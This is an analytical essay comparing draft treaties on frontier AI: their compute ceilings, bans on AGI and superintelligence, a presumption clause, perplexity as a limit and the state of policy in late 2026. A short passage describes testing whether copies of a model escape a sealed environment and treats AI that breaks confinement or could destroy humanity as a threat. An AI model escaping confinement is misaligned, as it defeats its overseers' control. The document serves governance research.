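# Prohibitions and Compute Limits in Draft Treaties on Frontier AI

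## The draft treaties and the quantities they limit

A draft treaty on frontier AI is a model text for an international agreement that would ban or cap the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023, but no government has adopted one. Nearly all of them limit the amount of computation used to make an AI system, and several also ban some class of very capable system.

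The drafters' chief worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would far outperform people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that states should postpone it until somebody does, possibly for decades. The paper's appendix contains a full draft agreement (the MIRI agreement). The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same case for a wider public, and its website has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft). Scher and colleagues add that a halt would also help against misuse, war and mass unemployment, and they hope for support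 from people who do not fear extinction from ASI. Whether the clauses would do what their drafters want is a separate question from whether these reasons are sound.

### Training compute, chips and clusters

Current AI models are neural networks, in effect very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through a training run, a computation that repeatedly feeds the network data, checks how far its output falls from a target and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The drafts differ on exactly what counts as a training run. Training compute is the total arithmetic in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by twenty-four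 zeros, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Scher and colleagues use.

A training run's total computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of the chips that perform it in FLOP per second. The book draft rates the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, at 990 trillion FLOP per second. At full speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and a hundred would need nearly four months. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data; Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed when they estimate costs. A limit on total FLOP alone does not restrict speed. A developer with few chips can reach the same total as one with many by running them for longer, which is one reason some drafters limit chips as well.

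Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first large-scale stage, the model learns general patterns from huge datasets. Post-training is any training after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. A developer can use post-training to add capability to an existing model, perhaps one from before the treaty, without repeating pre-training. The book draft therefore sets a lower compute ceiling for post-training than for training in general.

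Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out work. It does not change the model's parameters, so a limit on training does not cover it, but a developer can often get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews the proposals made since 2023, reports that some researchers would count only pre-training toward a compute limit, while others would also count post-training and inference.

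An AI chip is a processor specialised for the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's TPUs. The book's draft treaty defines AI chips by their main purpose and includes other hardware that could be effectively repurposed, with a bracketed note that an annex would have to specify which hardware counts. One chip is far too slow for a frontier model, so developers use fast links to connect thousands into a cluster that works on a single job. A small cluster of sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to the drafters, and individuals rarely own that many chips. The draft would begin monitoring clusters at roughly that size.

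### Why drafters limit compute

There are two arguments for using compute as the quantity to limit. First, capability tends to rise with training compute, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, so a model trained with a very large amount of compute may be dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues treat the total as an "initial filter" for choosing which models regulators should examine, with later tests used to judge each model. Second, compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase they take from Girish Sastry and colleagues. Satellites, infrared cameras and electricity records can reveal large data centres, chip makers and cloud companies can refuse customers, and auditors can count chips and hours.

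The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the practical half of the argument at more length in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), Aguirre (2025) points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Chips can also have built-in security features, like those that stop a phone from running unapproved software. A chip could check its own location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a licensed amount of computation. Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already have what a first version of these controls would need, and that verification would involve only a handful of large companies.

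Scholefield and colleagues are less confident about controls inside the hardware. They sort ways of verifying a treaty into four groups and rank these controls as the least feasible, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records. They write that such controls still need research and may require owners to refit or retire chips already in use. If the researchers are right, early enforcement would depend on older and cruder methods rather than on the chips themselves.

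Drafters also choose compute because the alternatives are worse. The number of parameters in a model rises with training compute but is harder to monitor. The quality of training data has no objective measure. A limit on what a model can do would address the actual concern most directly. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities in its proposal but concedes that they are hard to predict and that the threshold may be hard to enforce. Testing finished models does not yet solve this problem. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

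Compute is not a good measure of danger, and the drafters who chose it mostly knew they were choosing it because they could measure it. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Scaling laws are patterns in past results and could stop holding. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute a given capability requires, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. In November 2025 they judged that their proposal would suffice if states put it into effect at once, but warned that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it.

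### The drafts and their authors

The oldest text in this comparison is the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" (the 2023 compute-cap draft), which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023. It has thirteen short articles. States would prohibit AI systems above a compute ceiling, require safeguards for systems in a monitored band below it, and separately ban AGI and ASI. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling.

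Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for ControlAI, a campaign group. The plan's first phase, as described in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path*, is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Later phases set out how states could move from there to international coordination and safe use of very powerful AI. Bilge also wrote the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a certain amount of compute, and nobody could develop models above a higher amount.

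Two outlines followed in early 2025. Aguirre wants states to cap both the total compute behind any output of an AI model and the speed at which the model runs, backed by liability rules and licences. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is milder than the rest and sets no fixed ceiling. Developers above a threshold would have to pass audits, and states would pause a project if public AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable.

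The book draft and the MIRI agreement came later in 2025. Their restrictions are much the same, and they differ most clearly in who runs them. The book draft gives control of the treaty's agency to an executive council of fifteen members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, and let it grow, because those two states lead in AI and a small council can change the rules faster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The agreement has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter guide from May 2026.

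| Draft | Authors | Date | Form | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | Full articles | Ban above a compute ceiling, safeguards in a band below it; ban on AGI and ASI |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, for ControlAI | 2024 | Policy plan in phases | 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models |
| TAISC | Bilge | Before March 2025 | Tiered scheme, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it | Joint laboratory only above one compute threshold; ban above a higher one |
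| *Keep the Future Human*, chapter 8 | Aguirre | February 2025 | Policy outline | Caps on total compute and on running speed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Outline, a list of provisions | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause development |
| Book draft | Website of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Full articles, annexes mostly unwritten | Ban on ASI; ban above a compute ceiling, approval in a band below it; monitoring of chips |
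| MIRI agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Full articles | As in the book draft, under a council that starts with the US and China |

How closely anyone can examine a text depends on its form, which is listed in the column on form. Scholefield and colleagues' opening provision reads "Establish a compute threshold above which development should be regulated", and they leave the number and the method of counting to the safety institutes. A lawyer can agree or disagree with that provision but cannot check it for loopholes, because any loopholes would be in details that have not been written. Miotti and Wasil specify a number and a numerical format for the operations that count towards it, so a reader can ask what happens when a chip uses a different format. Three of the seven texts, the 2023 compute-cap draft, the book draft and the MIRI agreement, have operative articles, which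 state duties in legal form and can be examined word by word. The other four are useful for their ideas and for the options that these three leave out.

All three texts with operative articles set the general compute ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, but this is limited evidence of consensus because the texts come from a small group of authors. The MIRI agreement is a revision of the book draft, and Miotti and Bilge between them contributed to three of the other texts. The book drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that readers should treat their numbers "only as guesses".

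### Where governments stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty caps or bans the development of frontier AI. The nearest official measure was a voluntary American accord on "Super Intelligence". President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It came with an executive order, and the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

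Relations with China gave the drafters little more encouragement. In the same week, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In the opinion column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) wrote that nothing in the September accord legally compels its signatories to act. Mahmood also wrote that American policymakers want to extend their lead of six to twelve months over Chinese laboratories by up to two years before they negotiate. Mahmood thinks history makes a deal on those terms unlikely, since past arms control worked between rough equals or after one side had concluded that it could not win. If Mahmood is right, the MIRI agreement's plan for a two-member council faces its hardest obstacle before anyone discusses numerical limits.

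Several lawyers take a different view. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Koh and Walton (2026) had already called in September for urgent international legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*.

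One international AI treaty already exists and is easy to confuse with the drafts. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and eleven states from outside the Council, as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reports. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in general use, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, so it does not restrict the training runs that the drafters want to stop.

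### Three tests for a clause

By December, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on common limits to capability. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed the idea but wanted a global agreement. Fauchet wrote that the harder questions are the practical ones of what exactly the limits are, how to measure them and how to enforce them. Three tests apply those questions to the wording of a clause.

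A clause is precise if two inspectors who both want to apply it honestly would reach the same answer. The book draft bars Parties from housing AI chips "in so many different locations that it is infeasible" for the treaty's agency to monitor them all. Whether forty or four hundred sites is too many could depend on the size of the agency's staff, so two inspectors could easily disagree. Aguirre asks that definitions of prohibited development be "as crisp as possible". Precision matters because the MIRI agreement lets states carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop ASI if other methods fail, so a disagreement over a word could lead to an attack.

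A limit is **measurable** if an outsider can find out whether a state complies without taking the state's word for it. A thousand H100s running at full speed for a week can perform at most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the 10²⁴ ceiling. An inspector who knows that a site has that many chips and ran them for a week can therefore clear it without looking at any model. Over a month, the same chips could have performed about two and a half times the ceiling. The inspector then has to learn how much of the work was training and how much was inference for ordinary users, which is far more intrusive. The calculation also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about.

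A clause is **gameable** if someone can obey its letter and still get what it forbids. The book drafters give three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, as one example of a cluster that needs monitoring. An owner who puts each server in a different building, with no network between them, no longer has such a cluster, but can bring the servers back together later. The drafters anticipated this and forbid Parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" in order to evade the rule. This makes the clause harder to game but compliance harder to check, because an inspector who finds the servers apart now has to establish why the owner moved them.

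## Bans on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

All three texts with operative articles ban some class of very capable AI outright, regardless of the compute used. These clauses are capability bans, meaning they define the forbidden system by what it can do. The drafters disagree about how capable a system must be for the ban to apply.

Article II.4 of Miotti and Wasil's 2023 compute-cap draft requires states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, AGI, ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, for civilian or military purposes.

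The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a much higher level of capability. Article I of the MIRI agreement bars states from developing or deploying ASI, from seeking to do so, and from activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The agreement neither defines AGI nor bans it by name, but Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before ASI, and they want the halt to come before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Article I of the book draft is nearly identical, but it uses "shall not develop", the usual wording of a legal duty, where the MIRI agreement uses "does not develop".

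| Text | What the ban covers | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Developing and using human-level AI, AGI, ASI and other highly dangerous systems | AGI: human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". ASI: better than human level "in most or all domains" |
| MIRI agreement and book draft | Developing or deploying ASI, seeking to, and activities that materially advance toward it | ASI: AI superhuman enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" |
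| *Keep the Future Human* | Mainly a runaway to superintelligence; other powerful general AI stays legal under supervision | AGI: high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that can break out of its confinement, AI that improves other AI | Mostly a list of abilities |

A treaty also has to define superintelligence because governments no longer use the word in one sense. Otherwise, American and Chinese negotiators could agree to ban it and mean different things. The White House accord of September 2026 has "Super Intelligence" in its title but uses the term to refer broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. President Trump has told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*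 (2026).

### Two hard cases

A model might prove major theorems but do badly at some ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that one of its models has already started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A system might also be harmless as a single copy but become dangerous when thousands of copies work together.

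Miotti and Wasil's definition of AGI almost certainly covers the theorem-prover and many chatbots that people use every day, because a model can reach human level at a wide variety of tasks while failing at others. Article II.4 bans use as well as development, so a strict reading would outlaw those chatbots. The text does not specify whether "human-level" means the level of an average adult or a specialist, and two honest inspectors who chose differently would disagree about a large share of current models.

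Whether a system meets their definition of ASI depends on how an inspector divides human ability into domains. The definition gives five examples: general problem-solving, social skills, planning and strategic thinking, scientific research, and AI development. A theorem-prover that beat people at problem-solving, research and AI development would be ahead in three of the five, which counts as "most". An inspector who counted by occupation might find the same model ahead in only a few occupations.

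The system of many copies would probably come under the catch-all at the end of Article II.4. Article I of the draft defines "dangerous" AI systems to include any system that poses severe global or national security risks, but it does not define "highly dangerous", the phrase used in Article II.4. A state accused under the catch-all could argue that "highly" sets a higher bar.

The draft's capability ban is also narrower than its compute ban. States must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the compute ceiling, but only the development and use of AGI and ASI. A state that found an AGI trained below the ceiling could possess it or transfer it to an ally without violating Article II.4.

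The treaty text drafted by Scher and colleagues defines ASI by whether the AI could destroy humanity, regardless of how many domains it excels in. The introduction to their paper instead defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which would exempt a model with a single weakness. Under the treaty text, a theorem-prover that is weak in other areas is an ASI if those weaknesses would not prevent it from killing everyone. A tool that could only show a few people how to kill everyone is not an ASI, because the AI itself must be able to plan and execute the act.

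Nobody can test directly for the ability in Scher and colleagues' definition. They call the definition operational, which normally implies a procedure for measuring something, but they give no procedure. An inspector would have to infer the ability from lesser ones, such as skill at hacking or biology, and make assumptions about how much money and hardware the system could get and how hard people would fight back.

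A system made of many copies creates a different difficulty. The MIRI agreement defines AI as "a computational system", and ten thousand cooperating copies could be one system or ten thousand. If they are one, the same model could be lawful in a small data centre and an ASI in a large one with enough chips to run more copies. If inspectors assess each copy separately, the group never counts as an ASI. Scher and colleagues write that if a trained system could cause catastrophic harm through inference, states would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. Their agreement concentrates on preventing the training, so it does much less about a lawful model run in very large numbers.

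They also concede that their definition of AI, adapted from an American whistleblower bill, may be too broad, and that it should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent another kind of AI that the ban would not cover.

Aguirre would instead have states prohibit certain developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI, "which we already have" and which will involve many grey areas. An earlier chapter of the essay reads AGI as autonomous general intelligence, a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The theorem-prover scores high on intelligence but fails at ordinary tasks, which counts against its generality, so under this scheme states would probably manage it. Developers could exploit the three-part definition. A company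 could sell a model that acts only when prompted, and customers could write a short program that prompts it all day. With many copies, the autonomy may lie in how they direct each other, and an inspector who examined one copy would miss it.

The definitions in *A Narrow Path* are easier to test. Besides superintelligence, the plan would prohibit AI that can break out of the environment its developer confines it to, and AI that improves other AI systems. An inspector can put one or a thousand copies of a model in a sealed computer system and see whether any escape. The absence of an escape proves little if the model did not try or the seal was unusually good, but an escape shows that the ban covers the model. The ban on AI that improves other AI is harder to apply to the theorem-prover, since a new theorem might speed up training years later.

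### Predicting capability before training

Better wording would not remove a more basic objection to capability bans, which goes as follows:

1. A ban on ASI has to work before the system exists, because people may be unable to stop a finished one.
2. To apply the ban that early, an inspector has to know what a planned training run will produce.
3. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it.
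4. A capability ban alone therefore cannot show an inspector which runs to stop.

Scher and colleagues accept this. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they write that "no one has the technical ability" to predict those capabilities with confidence before training. Measurement after training is also falling behind. The evaluation group METR reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

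An inspector doesn't have to know the result of a training run in advance, because an inspector can also watch the run and stop it. The MIRI agreement gives its technical body that power for training in the monitored band. The body can request checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and can order a pause if they show worrying abilities. This works only if the abilities appear gradually and inspectors know how to look for them.

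An inspector can be fairly confident that a planned training run will not produce a superintelligence if it uses familiar methods and less compute than was used to train many harmless models. The argument that outcomes cannot be predicted is stronger for very large or unusual runs, which are the ones the ban is meant to address.

### The presumption clause

Scher and colleagues answer the objection in Article II.2(a) of their agreement. Under this provision, AI development that violates the training compute limits in Article IV, and that their technical body has not explicitly authorised, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article II of the book draft contains the same clause, with that treaty's own agency as the authorising body.

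The presumption clause changes what an accuser has to prove. Article I forbids states to "seek to develop" ASI, which is a matter of intent. Without the presumption, an accuser would have to show both that a company ran the training and what it hoped to get from it, and evidence of intent is mostly in private messages and people's heads. With the presumption, the accuser only has to show that the training exceeded the compute ceiling without a permit. If a company trains a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling, and never applies for approval, the agreement treats the run as an attempt at ASI even if everybody believes the company wanted better forecasts. Under some drug laws, courts similarly infer an intent to sell from possession above a set quantity.

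The presumption concerns only the aim, so it does not turn the weather model into an ASI. The clause avoids the problem of prediction because nobody has to work out what the model can do.

The presumption about developers' aims has some basis. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI laboratories openly state the goal of surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks. Honest developers also have good reason to apply for a permit, so training in secret is some evidence of a bad purpose. But an honest developer may be denied a permit, because inspectors from both the United States and China must approve a run in the monitored band, and either country's inspectors might refuse out of rivalry.

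The sentence also leaves several questions open:

- It does not define "limits". Article IV prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval above 10²² FLOP. If "limits" means only the prohibition, an unapproved run of 10²³ FLOP breaks the agreement but does not trigger the presumption. If it includes the approval rule, a university that forgot to apply for a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP stands accused of trying to build a superintelligence. By the drafters' estimates, sixteen H100s could finish that run in about two weeks.
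- It has no exception for accidents. A developer could plan a run just under the ceiling, restart it after a hardware fault and finish slightly over. The drafters want to prevent people from creating ASI by accident, so they may well have intended this.
- It does not give the accused a chance to rebut the assumption. Article I does commit the parties to a process for resolving disputes, and a developer's home state could presumably offer evidence there.

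Whether the presumption can be rebutted is a serious question because the agreement permits attacks on ASI facilities as a last resort. If states may treat the presumed aim as the real one, the weather model's data centre could become a target.

The presumption is harder to defend when the accused is a person. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth. Criminal courts normally require the prosecution to prove this kind of intent. Article II's definitions apply only "for the purposes of this Agreement", so the presumption would not automatically bind a criminal court. States that created the offence would have to decide whether to include it.

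The presumption also does not apply below the limits. Someone who found a way to build ASI with 10²¹ FLOP would still violate Article I, but the accuser would have to prove the aim or the capability by ordinary means. The same applies to an owner who runs many copies of a lawful model, because that is not training. The presumption saves inspectors from predicting the outcome of each run, but the people who set the limits still have to predict that no run below them will produce anything catastrophic.

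The ban on activities that "materially advance" toward ASI helps protect against methods that need less compute. On its own, that phrase could cover a better chip, a mathematics paper or a course for engineers. Article I narrows it to activities "as described in this Agreement", but Article II.3 defines dangerous AI activities differently, as those that "substantially increase the risk" of ASI. It leaves the details to Articles IV to IX, which the technical body's work may extend. If a state were accused of an activity outside those articles, it and its accuser would disagree about whether the articles are a complete list or only examples.

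### New yardsticks in late 2026

Three years after Miotti and Wasil's draft, the companies that build frontier models began to propose capability limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the principle that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

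Altman and Brockman's position is far from that of the treaties. They think it imperative to continue building smarter AI and want to control how far superintelligence gets ahead of people, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop anyone from building it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a threshold that no developer may pass without proven safeguards is a limit if somebody enforces it. But the principles do not specify which people the threshold is measured against, and an average adult, the best specialist in a field and a laboratory full of specialists with AI tools would give very different ceilings.

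OpenAI suggests perplexity as the unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of modern AI's ability comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict.

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. Evaluators then take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* over the text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing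 between two equally likely options each time.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). According to overfeed.news, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

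Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. It also identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can move the number by changing the mix of training or the format of the test, and a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

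Loss can be a poor guide to the capability of finished models, as the figures in that report show. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

### Perplexity in a treaty

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on compute but not a limit on perplexity, which applies however little compute a developer needed to reach it. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone. Perplexity also falls steadily during a training run, so a developer could stop when it reached the limit.

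The advantage covers only pre-training. thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which uses models whose parameters are public, estimates that capability scores among reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a margin from 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly once a cap has left post-training and longer computation as the only ways to improve.

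A precise treaty limit would have to specify both the test text and the scoring method. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token, though inspectors could correct for much of that by averaging over characters. The choice of text is harder, because a limit measured on source code could miss a model that was exceptionally good at biology. OpenAI's principles would limit models to a multiple of human ability, but a loss of 0.76 on source code cannot be converted into such a multiple. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

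Developers could also easily evade a perplexity limit by making their models score worse. Before an inspection, a company could adjust its model to spread probability more evenly over the possible tokens. This would raise the model's perplexity without changing how the model ranks the tokens, and the company could reverse it afterwards. Inspectors with full access to the model could detect the adjustment, but they would find it harder to catch a company that had left material resembling the test out of pre-training and planned to add it later.

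A perplexity limit handles neither of the hard cases well. A limit somewhat above 0.76 would have stopped OpenAI's theorem-prover in pre-training, whatever its weaknesses, but nobody could have known beforehand that this was the right number. A model's perplexity is the same whether its owner runs one copy or a million. Some future AI might not predict tokens, and would then have no perplexity to measure.

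Perplexity would be more useful to a treaty as a warning sign than as the definition of what is banned. The MIRI agreement already entitles its technical body to checkpoints from runs in the monitored band. If a checkpoint reached a much lower perplexity than earlier models had with the same compute, inspectors would learn that the developer had found a better method, which they could not learn from a FLOP count. They would need a test text that no developer had trained on, held by a party that both the United States and China trusted.

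## Ceilings on training compute

Nobody can test a system's abilities before it is trained, but a developer can calculate its total training compute in advance, so the drafts set their main limit on compute. Six of the seven drafts give a numerical ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

| Draft | Ban above | Lighter rules from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
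| MIRI agreement and book draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| TAISC | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP, joint laboratory only |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No fixed ceiling | Safety institutes would choose |

The oldest figures come from Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under Article II of their draft, states would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", and require safeguards such as outside audits starting at 10²¹ FLOP, the "Danger Threshold". Miotti and Wasil revised the paper in September 2025 and kept both numbers. They call compute a proxy for capability but don't explain why they chose these two thresholds. One H100 at full speed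 would reach the Danger Threshold in about twelve days, leaving aside the draft's rule on number formats, so a regulator would have to keep track of individual chips.

The MIRI agreement has the same ceiling but starts its monitored band ten times higher, at 10²² FLOP. Article IV of the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same figures as the MIRI agreement, and both texts set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

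The TAISC figures come from Scholefield and colleagues, and those for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). Miotti helped write both *A Narrow Path* and the 2023 draft, though their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. The most likely reason for the difference is that *A Narrow Path* describes a first phase that governments might accept soon, and a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have banned any model known at the time.

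In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and limits a model in use to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the speed of about a hundred thousand H100s. Aguirre defines this speed as the compute that went into an output, divided by the time since the previous output. The count includes every computation that could have changed the output, so thousands of copies that build on each other's work would count together, while copies serving separate customers would not. Of the limits in the table, the speed limit comes closest to dealing with a harmless model that becomes dangerous when its owner runs a very large number of copies.

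The draft treaty by Scholefield and colleagues leaves the ceiling on training compute to the safety institutes, so states cannot tell from the text what they would be giving up.

Domestic laws also use compute thresholds, but higher ones. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports from developers above 10²⁶ FLOP. These rules only impose duties on developers, whereas three of the drafts would ban training at a tenth of the EU threshold. The drafts' supporters would have to explain to governments why existing regulators set their thresholds so much higher.

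### Where existing models fall

Developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and training data, or from the chips used and the length of training. When that information is unavailable, it uses test scores. The table also includes MIRI's figure for gpt-oss-120B.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Ceilings it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | None |
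| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2023 draft, MIRI agreement, book draft |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The same three |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The same three |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The same three and TAISC |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same three and TAISC |

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its earlier paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 above 10²³. The number above 10²⁴ was between those counts, probably from 50 to 100. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore prohibit a good deal of what ordinary AI companies already do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars, which many start-ups could raise.

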